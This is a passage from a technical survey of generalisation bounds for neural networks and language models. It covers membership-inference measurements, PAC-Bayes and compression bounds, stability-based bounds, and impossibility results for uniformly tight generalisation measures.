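| 302 million | one pass | 0.689 | 0.21 |
| 489 million | one pass | 0.547 | 0.05 |
| 1,018 million | one pass | 0.553 | 0.05 |
| 44 million | one pass | 0.620 | 0.13 |
| 44 million | two passes over half the data | 0.744 | 0.28 |
| 140 million | ten passes | 0.797 | 0.36 |

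The conversion allows for the least favourable shape of the curve. If the curve is concave, the advantage can be as large as $2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1$, which is 0.40 for the model with 85 million weights.

Repeated passes over the training data made the attack more successful. The effect of model size is less clear. When Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million documents, larger models were easier to attack. When the data grew in proportion to the model, the attack's AUC rose with model size up to 85 million weights and then varied irregularly.

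Hayes and colleagues drew the training data of the target and of the reference models from the same pool, which was twice as large as each training set. Their attacker therefore has some information about which other documents the target may have trained on, whereas the test in the definition of $J$ uses only the hypothesis, one example and the distribution. These numbers bound $J$ only if reference models trained on fresh documents would work about as well. That seems likely for such large samples, but the experiment does not check it.

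An average advantage is also a poor guide to single documents. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be training data for the 140-million-weight model, 713 actually were. Even for the most exposed of these documents, an attacker would still need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating the next 50 tokens.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier evaluations overstated the attack's effectiveness. Its advantage largely shrank when the models used standard measures against overfitting or started from a pretrained network, without any loss in the models' accuracy. The attack's precision (the share of accepted examples that were training data) also fell sharply when the attacker set cut-offs with reference models and when training examples were rare among the candidates. For example, a test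 that accepts 1% of training examples and 0.01% of others has a precision of 99% if half of the candidates are training examples, but only 50% if one in a hundred is. Its advantage is 0.0099 in both cases, so low precision in practice does not imply a lower $J$.

These measurements can show that $J$ is large but not that it is small, since a better test may exist. They also give a lower bound on any guarantee that covers all parametric losses. If the attack on the model with 85 million weights carries over to fresh reference data, no such guarantee can be below 0.22. A guarantee for a single loss can be lower.

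### PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with random weights

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. Bounds based on classical complexity measures had been vacuous for networks that SGD found on real data. They used the PAC-Bayes inequality, which gives a bound that grows with the relative entropy between the posterior and the prior.

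One of their networks had about 470,000 weights and was trained on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They started from the weights SGD had found and replaced each one with a Gaussian distribution. Then they adjusted the means and variances to minimise the bound, which adds about as much noise as the network can take without losing much accuracy.

The resulting relative entropy was 5,144 nats, about 0.01 per weight, and the training error of the noisy network was 2.8%. The square-root form of the inequality adds $\sqrt{5{,}144/110{,}000}\approx0.22$ to the training error, giving a bound of about 24%. Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper form, which limits the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities equal to the training error and the true error. Here the limit is about $5{,}144/55{,}000\approx0.094$, which gives a bound of 16.1%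 on the true error. The measured test error was 3.4%.

The guarantee covers a classifier that draws new weights at random for every prediction. It does not apply to the original network, which had a test error of 1.8%. When Dziugaite and Roy trained on random labels, the relative entropy rose to about 201,000 nats and the bound was vacuous, as it has to be. So unlike uniform stability, this bound differs between true and random labels.

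### Compression

The other common way to tighten the bound is to compress the network. Before seeing the data, we fix a code that assigns each hypothesis a string of bits, with no string the beginning of another. A hypothesis with a code of $C$ bits gets the weight $2^{-C}$ in the Occam's razor bound. For a margin of 0.1 with 60,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, the code can have at most about 1,700 bits, or some 200 bytes. The learner may search among large networks as long as the one it returns has a short code.

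Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied this to GPT-2, an early language model. They restricted the training updates to low-rank matrices within a small random subspace, a method they call SubLoRA, and treated each document as one example. A bound for a language model is vacuous if it is no better than guessing uniformly among the possible tokens, which gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token for GPT-2. Their bounds beat this baseline, but the compression was so severe that the model's text is incoherent, with one sample beginning "th he the startedt at its".

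The same group's *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens rather than documents, which makes $m$ much larger and allows a much longer code. Quantisation, which rounds the weights to a few possible values, is then enough compression, and a quantised GPT-2 with the best bounds writes visibly more coherent text. But the guarantee only covers how well the model predicts a newly drawn next token after contexts that occur in the training data, not how well it predicts new documents.

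### A guarantee for a fine-tuned language model

Fine-tuning is an easier case, because the code has to describe only the change to the model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, programming exercises and database queries. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

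A teacher network was first fine-tuned with an ordinary method. A student then learned to imitate the teacher by changing only a few numbers per layer, each quantised to one of five values. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy, and their code was on average 14,796 times shorter. Without the teacher, the bounds were 15% worse.

A language model chooses its tokens at random, which the usual proof does not allow for. Zhu and colleagues use a known trick. Adding a random number from a suitable distribution to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The random numbers do not depend on the hypothesis, so they can count as part of the data. If each training prompt gets $n$ answers, and we measure accuracy on $m_0$ randomly chosen training prompts, the true accuracy is at least the measured one minus

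$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(3/\delta)}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2m_0}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. They used $n=64$, $m_0=4{,}096$ and $\delta=0.05$, so the second term is 0.022. The number of training prompts ranged from 438,908 for general knowledge to 2,544,390 for database queries.

The bounds were 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning. On the three smaller data sets, the size of the code accounts for 7 to 8 points, which is most of the penalty. Solving for $C$ gives roughly 6,000 to 9,000 bits, about a kilobyte.

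A code this short also limits $J$, because a student whose code has at most $C$ bits whatever the sample belongs to a class of at most $2^C$ hypotheses. The bound for finite classes then limits $J$ to 0.07 or 0.08 for every parametric loss and every distribution, whereas ordinary training has a capacity of at least 0.9 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The student gets the better guarantee because a kilobyte cannot hold the answers to 450,000 random questions.

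The guarantee does not cover the teacher, which is more accurate, and it applies only to new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. The theorem also requires the original model to be independent of the training prompts. The prompts come largely from public collections, some older than the model, so its developers may have included them in its original training data. Zhu and colleagues do not test for this.

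### Prompts and sparse features

Optimising a prompt does not change the language model, so a bound for the prompt applies to the system that people would use. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains why such bounds are still hard to get from small samples. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length, so under a uniform prior each token loosens the bound. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token prompt has a negative log-probability of about 216 nats under this prior, which gives a margin of 0.33 with 1,000 examples and a vacuous one with 100. If the prior is instead a language model that gives plausible prompts a negative log-probability of 3 nats per token, the margin with 1,000 examples falls to 0.18.

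*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a network's loss using the number of features from a learned dictionary that its internal activations use, instead of the number of weights. For GPT-2 small, nearly all of the dictionary's 24,576 features were active. With a calibration sample of 200,000, the bound was 14.84 bits, only slightly better than guessing, while the measured loss was 7.37. With a sample of 32,000, the bound was 20.11 bits, which is vacuous. Gemma-2B, a larger model with a larger vocabulary, had better bounds at both sample sizes.

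| Bound | Model | Sample size | Guarantee | Measured | Trivial value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | 470,000 weights, digits | 55,000 | error at most 16.1% | 3.4% | 50% | network with random weights |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | GPT-2 small | 200,000 | at most 14.84 bits | 7.37 bits | 15.62 bits | network described by sparse features |
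| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | Gemma-2B | 200,000 | at most 13.60 bits | 6.43 bits | 17.97 bits | network described by sparse features |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 438,908 to 2,544,390 | 6–11 points below measured accuracy | varies by task | 0% accuracy | quantised student |

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) makes the same criticism of most earlier bounds, which apply to a noisy, quantised or compressed version of the network even though the original may behave differently. It proposes bounds for unmodified trained networks. Such bounds have to use more than the training error, because the same networks also reach zero training error on random labels.

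A held-out test set is better than any of these bounds for measuring how well a network works. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.014 for 10,000 test images and any network, compressed or not. Zhu and colleagues want to use their bounds to certify specialised models before deployment, but 4,096 prompts kept out of training would give a margin of about 2 points for the teacher itself. A bound computed from the training data is more interesting as an explanation, because it identifies a property, such as a short code or a tolerance for noise, that is enough for a small gap.

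### Bounds over the weights that training visits

A different line of work leaves the network alone and replaces the hypothesis class by the set of weights that one training run passes through. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most of these results have a common form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest gap (true risk minus training risk) along the path is at most of order

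$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of the path}+\text{dependence of the path on the sample}+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The complexity term can be the number of small balls needed to cover the training path, or the path's fractal dimension. More recent versions use the total length of the shortest tree that connects the visited weights, or an effective number of distinct points. If training settles into a small region, the last thousand steps add little more to the complexity term than a single step would.

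The dependence term is a strong form of mutual information between the sample and the path, measuring the largest factor by which their joint probability exceeds the product of their separate probabilities. Leroux and colleagues report that nobody has a usable bound on it for deep networks trained with SGD or Adam (a popular variant of SGD). But we cannot drop the term. Suppose the path consists only of the final weights, so its complexity is zero, and the network has fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 with a gap of 0.9. With the constants in a version by Rayna Andreeva and colleagues, the dependence term must then be at least about 8,800 nats.

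Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replace this term by a stability assumption. Take any rule for picking weights from the path, such as the ones with the largest gap. After we replace $J_0$ training examples and train again with the same random choices, the new path must contain weights whose loss on any given point differs from the old one by at most $\beta J_0$ on average over the training randomness. Under this assumption, for a path of $T$ weight vectors and a loss in $[0,1]$,

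$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{h\,\in\,\text{path}}\big(L_D(h)-L_S(h)\big)\Big] \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{J_0}}+2J_0\beta.$$

To see why, we divide the sample into groups of $J_0$ examples. If we replace one group and train again, the new training path is independent of the old group, so ordinary uniform convergence over $T$ hypotheses applies to those $J_0$ examples. Returning to the original path adds $J_0\beta$ to the bound for the training risk and another $J_0\beta$ for the true risk. We may choose $J_0$ freely. In the general form of the result, $J_0=1$ with a single output gives a stability bound, and $J_0=m$ with a fixed class gives classical uniform convergence.

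The assumption follows if each step of training is stable and the loss is Lipschitz in the weights, but the constants add up over the steps. For smooth convex losses, $\beta$ is of order $T^2/m$ in the worst case after $T$ steps on $m$ examples. With 500 steps and 50,000 examples, that is 5, before constants. For non-convex losses, Tuci and colleagues prove that SGD satisfies the assumption if it keeps the weights in a ball, the loss and its gradient are Lipschitz, and the step size at step $t$ is proportional to $1/t$. Real training runs rarely meet all of these conditions. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, object that stability proofs use global Lipschitz constants, which are not available for non-convex losses.

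In *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, Cayci (2025) proves uniform stability for deep networks trained with a second-order method. The proof requires very wide networks with smooth activations, weights that stay near their starting values, and a condition on the network's gradients that keeps different training inputs distinguishable. Under these conditions, the stability bound improves as the network gets wider.

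Tuci and colleagues estimated $\beta$ instead of proving a value for it. They took two trained networks, a vision transformer for CIFAR-100 and a graph network for images of digits, and continued training them on new data for 500 steps. Then they replaced 50 training examples, trained again, and compared the two paths on 500 held-out examples. The vision transformer's largest measured gap along the path ranged from 6 to 13 percentage points across settings, while the bounds ranged from 68% to 105%. For the graph network, the gap was about 5 percentage points and the bounds ranged from 48% to 76%.

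These figures are estimates, not guarantees, because 500 points cannot represent the worst possible input. The estimate of $\beta$ is therefore optimistic, as Tuci and colleagues partly acknowledge. For the 0–1 loss, a more accurate $\beta$ may make the bound vacuous. The published values of $\beta$, between 0.00006 and 0.0006, look more like averages over the 500 points than maxima. Suppose the prediction for one borderline input changes in half of all runs when we replace 50 examples. Then $\beta$ is at least 0.01, and the best choice of $J_0$ gives a bound of about 1.9, which is vacuous because the 0–1 loss never exceeds 1.

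The assumption must also hold for every possible pair of samples, including samples with random labels. For a single output with $J_0=1$, the bound on the expected gap is $2\beta$. Training that fits random CIFAR-10 labels has an expected gap of 0.9, so its $\beta$ is at least 0.45, even if it is very stable on natural images.

### Stability that depends on the data

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, accept that any guarantee of stability must depend on the data set. They argue that gradient descent is stable on data for which the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. They illustrate this with a linear model and four training examples. Each example has one feature of its own and one shared by all four, and both features equal the example's label, which is $+1$ or $-1$.

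Gradient descent starts at zero. All four examples push the shared weight in the same direction, but only one example pushes each of the other weights, so the shared weight grows four times as fast. Training ends when the two weights that act on each example add up to 1, with 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each of the others. For a new example of the same kind, the model predicts 0.8 or $-0.8$, with the correct sign, and the loss (half the squared error) is 0.02. If we remove the shared feature, the model still fits the training data perfectly, but it predicts 0 for a new example and the loss is 0.5. These two losses also measure stability, because each equals the loss on a training example after we replace it and train again.

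Chatterjee and Zielinski define a measure of how well the gradients of different examples agree, and use it to bound the generalisation gap. The measure took very different values on real and random data in several common vision networks, whereas uniform stability does not depend on the data. But the measure has to be tracked throughout training, so it can be used to explain a completed run but not to guarantee the result of one in advance.

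Litman and Guo also follow a single training run. For squared loss, they prove that the change in a network's predictions on test inputs is a linear function of the change in its predictions on training inputs, however much the network's internal features change. The function depends on how the gradients of the outputs at test and training inputs overlap along the training path. In one experiment, it predicted the changes on test inputs with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165. Components of the training error that gradient descent never reduces have no effect on test predictions, so label noise confined to those components is harmless. Computing the function requires the gradients at the test inputs throughout training, but not the test labels.

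## Can a bound be tight for every learner and distribution?

Dziugaite and Roy guaranteed an error of at most 16.1% for a network with a measured error of 3.4%. A better proof might narrow that gap, but Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no bound can stay close to the true error for every learner and distribution when the hypothesis class is rich compared with the sample.

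### Uniformly tight bounds and estimators

A typical bound adds a complexity term $C(h,S)$ to the training error. The term may depend on the hypothesis and the sample, for example through the size of a network's weights. The bound is uniformly tight for a class $H$, with accuracy $\varepsilon$, if

$$L_S(h)+C(h,S)-\varepsilon \;\le\; L_D(h) \;\le\; L_S(h)+C(h,S)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every learner that returns hypotheses from $H$ and every distribution that some hypothesis in $H$ labels without error. "Uniform" here refers to pairs of a learner and a distribution. In uniform convergence it refers to the hypotheses in a class, and in uniform generalisation to the parametric losses.

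An estimator $E(h,S)$ estimates the true risk $L_D(h)$ from the hypothesis $h$ and the sample $S$. Gastpar and colleagues call a class estimable with accuracy $\varepsilon$ if a single estimator is within $\varepsilon$ of $L_D(h)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all these learners and distributions. A uniformly tight bound is such an estimator. Conversely, setting $C = E - L_S + \varepsilon$ turns an estimator with accuracy $\varepsilon$ into a bound with accuracy $2\varepsilon$. Ruling out accurate estimators is therefore enough to rule out tight bounds.

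A class with uniform convergence is estimable, because the training error is an accurate estimate of the true error for every learner. The question is open for classes too rich for uniform convergence, such as large neural networks.

### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. For their main set, they varied seven settings, such as depth, width and batch size, over three values each, which gave 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. They trained all of them to about the same low training loss. Almost all reached 99% training accuracy, but their generalisation gaps differed widely.

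Almost all existing bounds were vacuous on such networks, so Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by how well it ranked the networks by generalisation gap. Their coefficient is 1 if the measure and the gap always put two networks in the same order, $-1$ if they always put them in opposite orders, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | Over all networks | Changing one setting at a time |
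|---|---|---|
| Bound from the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Bound from sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| The true gap plus noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Sharpness is how easily a change in the weights raises the training error. The second column guards against coincidence. A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise guessed would score 0.362 in the first column but only 0.11 in the second.

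*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) takes the score of 0.398 as a sign of limited explanatory power. That seems a little harsh, since even the true gap with slight noise scores only 0.487. But a bound that ranks well need not be tight, because multiplying it by a thousand leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Estimating from the output and the sample

Gastpar and colleagues prove that for a class of large VC dimension $d$ and at most $d/2$ examples, no estimator of the true error is accurate to better than about 1/8. The student register illustrates why. It has $d$ students, and we have to estimate the true error of a table of birthdays (odd or even), given the table and a sample of $m \le d/2$ draws that it fits.

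If the table comes from a learner that always returns this table when it fits the sample, and the table happens to be correct, its true error is 0. If it comes from an ERM that picks at random among the tables that fit, about half of its entries for the students missing from the sample are wrong, so its true error is about 1/4 or more.

If the correct table is random, then, given the sample, every table that fits is equally likely to be correct, and the ERM also chooses each of them with equal probability. The pair of table and sample therefore has the same distribution whether the table is the correct one or the ERM's choice, so we cannot tell the two cases apart. Every estimate is at least 1/8 away from 0 or from 1/4, so in at least one case the estimate is off by about 1/8 or more at least half the time.

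A bound that is tight for every learner has to cover even a learner that already prefers the correct table. Gastpar and colleagues also stress that the rest of the setting is ordinary. The students could be a collection of photographs, and the sample could be half as large as the collection.

They apply the theorem to any formula that uses only the class, the hypothesis and the sample, which in their view includes bounds based on the VC dimension, weight norms, margins and sharpness, and PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior. Dziugaite and Roy's bound is valid for every distribution, but it is reasonably tight on handwritten digits only because SGD finds weights there that are close to their starting values and tolerate noise.

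### When we know the learner

An estimator can do better if it takes into account which learner produced the hypothesis. For example, if a learner ignores its data, its training error is a good estimate of its true error. Gastpar and colleagues therefore let the estimator depend on a complete description of the learner. They show that even then, no estimator is accurate on all distributions if the learner does well on a suitable part of a rich class.

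The main example uses parities. A parity function selects some positions in a string of bits and returns whether the number of ones there is odd or even. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all strings. So if the strings are uniformly random and labelled by a parity, a learner that returns a parity has a true error of either 0 or 1/2.

Suppose the correct parity uses only the first $m+1$ bits. There are then $m+1$ unknowns, one for whether the parity uses each bit, and each training example gives one linear equation (modulo 2) in them. With probability above 0.57 the $m$ equations are independent, and then exactly two such parities fit the sample. In at least half of those cases, exactly one of the two uses the first bit.

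A learner that prefers parities ignoring the first bit returns the one of the two that does so. If all parities on these bits were equally likely in advance, this one is correct with probability 1/2, and the sample gives no information about whether it is. Its true error is either 0 or 1/2, and any estimate is at least 1/4 away from one of these values. So every estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least $0.57\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\approx0.14$. For learners that make no random choices, Gastpar and colleagues raise this to 0.32 if there are at least six examples.

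The result is stronger with 11 labels, when the bits become numbers from 0 to 10 and the parity becomes a weighted sum modulo 11. Two such functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so the true error is either 0 or 0.91. Every estimator is then off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4, which is hardly better than choosing between the two values by coin toss.

If the correct function is one that the learner prefers, the learner finds it on about 91% of samples with 11 labels, but on only about 61% with parities. A valid bound has to allow for the samples on which the learner is wrong, so it is loose on many of those where the learner is right. Gastpar and colleagues note that neural networks can represent parities, and that SGD provably learns some of them with certain specially designed networks.

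For parities, a learner can avoid the problem by covering slightly fewer bits and holding out a few examples. Suppose it has 1,000 examples, sets ten aside and looks only for parities on the first 980 bits instead of 1,000. The other 990 examples identify one such parity, except with probability of about 0.001. A wrong parity labels all ten held-out examples correctly with probability $2^{-10}$, also about 0.001, so we can check whether the learner has succeeded. The impossibility therefore depends on the learner fitting its whole sample, and on the sample being barely large enough for the functions it prefers.

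### Which learners have tight bounds

The follow-up paper, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), makes the role of the learner's preferences explicit. It considers a learner that, given $m$ examples, returns a member of some set $F$ whenever one fits them. If $F$ contains about $2^m$ functions, any two of which disagree on about half of the inputs, then there is a collection of distributions on which every estimator is off by nearly 1/4 with probability at least 0.16. Each wrong function fits $m$ random examples with probability about $2^{-m}$, so on average about one wrong function fits the sample along with the correct one.

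Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of the same effect in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*. In everyday terms, $2^m+1$ forecasters answer $m$ yes-or-no questions, and the learner picks the one with the best record. One forecaster is always right and the others toss coins. With probability about 0.37, exactly one coin-tosser also has a perfect record, and the chosen forecaster's true success rate is then equally likely to be 1 or 1/2. With 20 questions, this takes about a million forecasters.

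The 2025 paper also proves that a learner has a tight bound if removing a block of examples hardly changes its loss. We can retrain the learner without the block and test the result on the block. The retrained hypothesis has nearly the same loss as the original, so its error on the block estimates the loss of both. The parity learner lacks this stability, because removing even one example can change which parity it outputs.

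The same paper relates tight bounds to the conditional variance of the learner's loss. If several distributions are equally likely, the best estimate of the true error, in mean square, is the average true error given the sample, and the mean squared error of that estimate is the conditional variance. When two parities fit the sample, the true error is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so the estimate is off by 1/4 and the conditional variance is 1/16. As of November 2025, Gastpar and colleagues did not know of a single quantity that is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound.

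A small gap is sufficient but not necessary for estimating the true error. If the learning capacity tends to 0, so does the gap on every distribution, and the training error becomes an accurate estimate. But we can also estimate the true error of the learner that memorises birthdays, which has a training error of 0 and a true error of about 0.30. If it guesses at random on students missing from its sample, its true error is half the probability that the next student is missing. The classical Good–Turing method estimates that probability as the share of draws whose student occurs exactly once in the sample. This estimate has a mean squared error of order $1/m$ for every distribution.

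Feldman and colleagues extend this to classifiers that combine a simple rule with a list of memorised exceptions. Their estimate is the share of training examples that occur only once and that the rule gets wrong. If the rule comes from a class of VC dimension $d$, the estimate's mean squared error is at most of order $d\ln(m/d)/m$ for every distribution and labelling.

### Overfitting and underfitting

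A guarantee that training and true error are close does not make either of them small. As Ebtekar and colleagues put it, uniform convergence rules out overfitting but not underfitting, where even the training error is high. In their toy problem on the numbers 0 to 18, the correct function is $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$, modulo 19, and we learn with the class of functions $a_1x+a_0$. Subtracting any function in the class from the correct one leaves a cubic polynomial, which is zero for at most three inputs. So however many examples we collect, every function in the class is wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs.

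The alternative is a class rich enough to fit any data, with some hypotheses given more weight in advance, as in the Occam's razor bound. This rules out underfitting, but the bound is small only if a hypothesis that fits the data was given a large weight. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that we can provably prevent underfitting or overfitting, but not both.

Past experience does not remove the need for an assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each solved problem as a single example in a larger learning problem and repeat the counting argument. Whatever functions came up before, every candidate for the next function has the same number of possible continuations. In their example, each creature in a population computes its own function on the numbers 0 to 18 and survives a day only if it gives the right answer. If the initial population contains every function in equal numbers, creatures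 that survive three days have only a 1 in 19 chance of surviving a new question on the fourth.

These counts treat all functions as equally likely, which nobody expects of real data. Ebtekar and colleagues instead favour functions computed by short programs that can draw on all the information already available. They prove that a predictor built on this preference does about as well as any predictor whose code contains no extra information about the data. However, their predictor is not computable. Gastpar and colleagues propose, more modestly, that anyone who publishes a bound should name the distributions on which it is meant to be tight, or state an assumption about the learner.

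### Is a validation set enough?

Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may read their theorems differently. One could argue that in real problems some learner does succeed on all the distributions considered, that published bounds do not fit the paper's definitions, or that uniform tightness is unimportant because we can check whether a bound is tight for a particular trained model. The theorems also do not show that any specific bound is loose for a specific network.

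The check requires a validation set, which already gives the tight bound that the theorems show is impossible with the training sample alone. With 10,000 held-out examples, the margin is 0.014 whatever the learner or distribution. A validation set is therefore enough to decide whether one trained model works on data like its validation data.

Gastpar and colleagues object that a validation set only measures the result afterwards and gives little insight into why a learner succeeds. A bound such as the VC bound predicts how learners behave under many conditions and can guide the design of new learners. Gastpar and colleagues concede that the VC bound is vacuous for the networks in question. They also consider the information-theoretic bounds that can be estimated tightly no more informative than a validation set, because such bounds do not identify the property of the learner and the data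 that led to success.

A validation set also loses accuracy if a team keeps using it to decide what to try next. With 1,000 models chosen in advance, the margin for 10,000 examples is 0.023. If the team instead picks each model after learning whether the last one beat the previous best, up to about $2^{1000}$ different models could come up, and the union bound gives a margin of 0.19. Methods from adaptive data analysis, such as adding noise to the reported scores for differential privacy, reduce this loss by limiting how much the choice of the next model depends on the validation examples.
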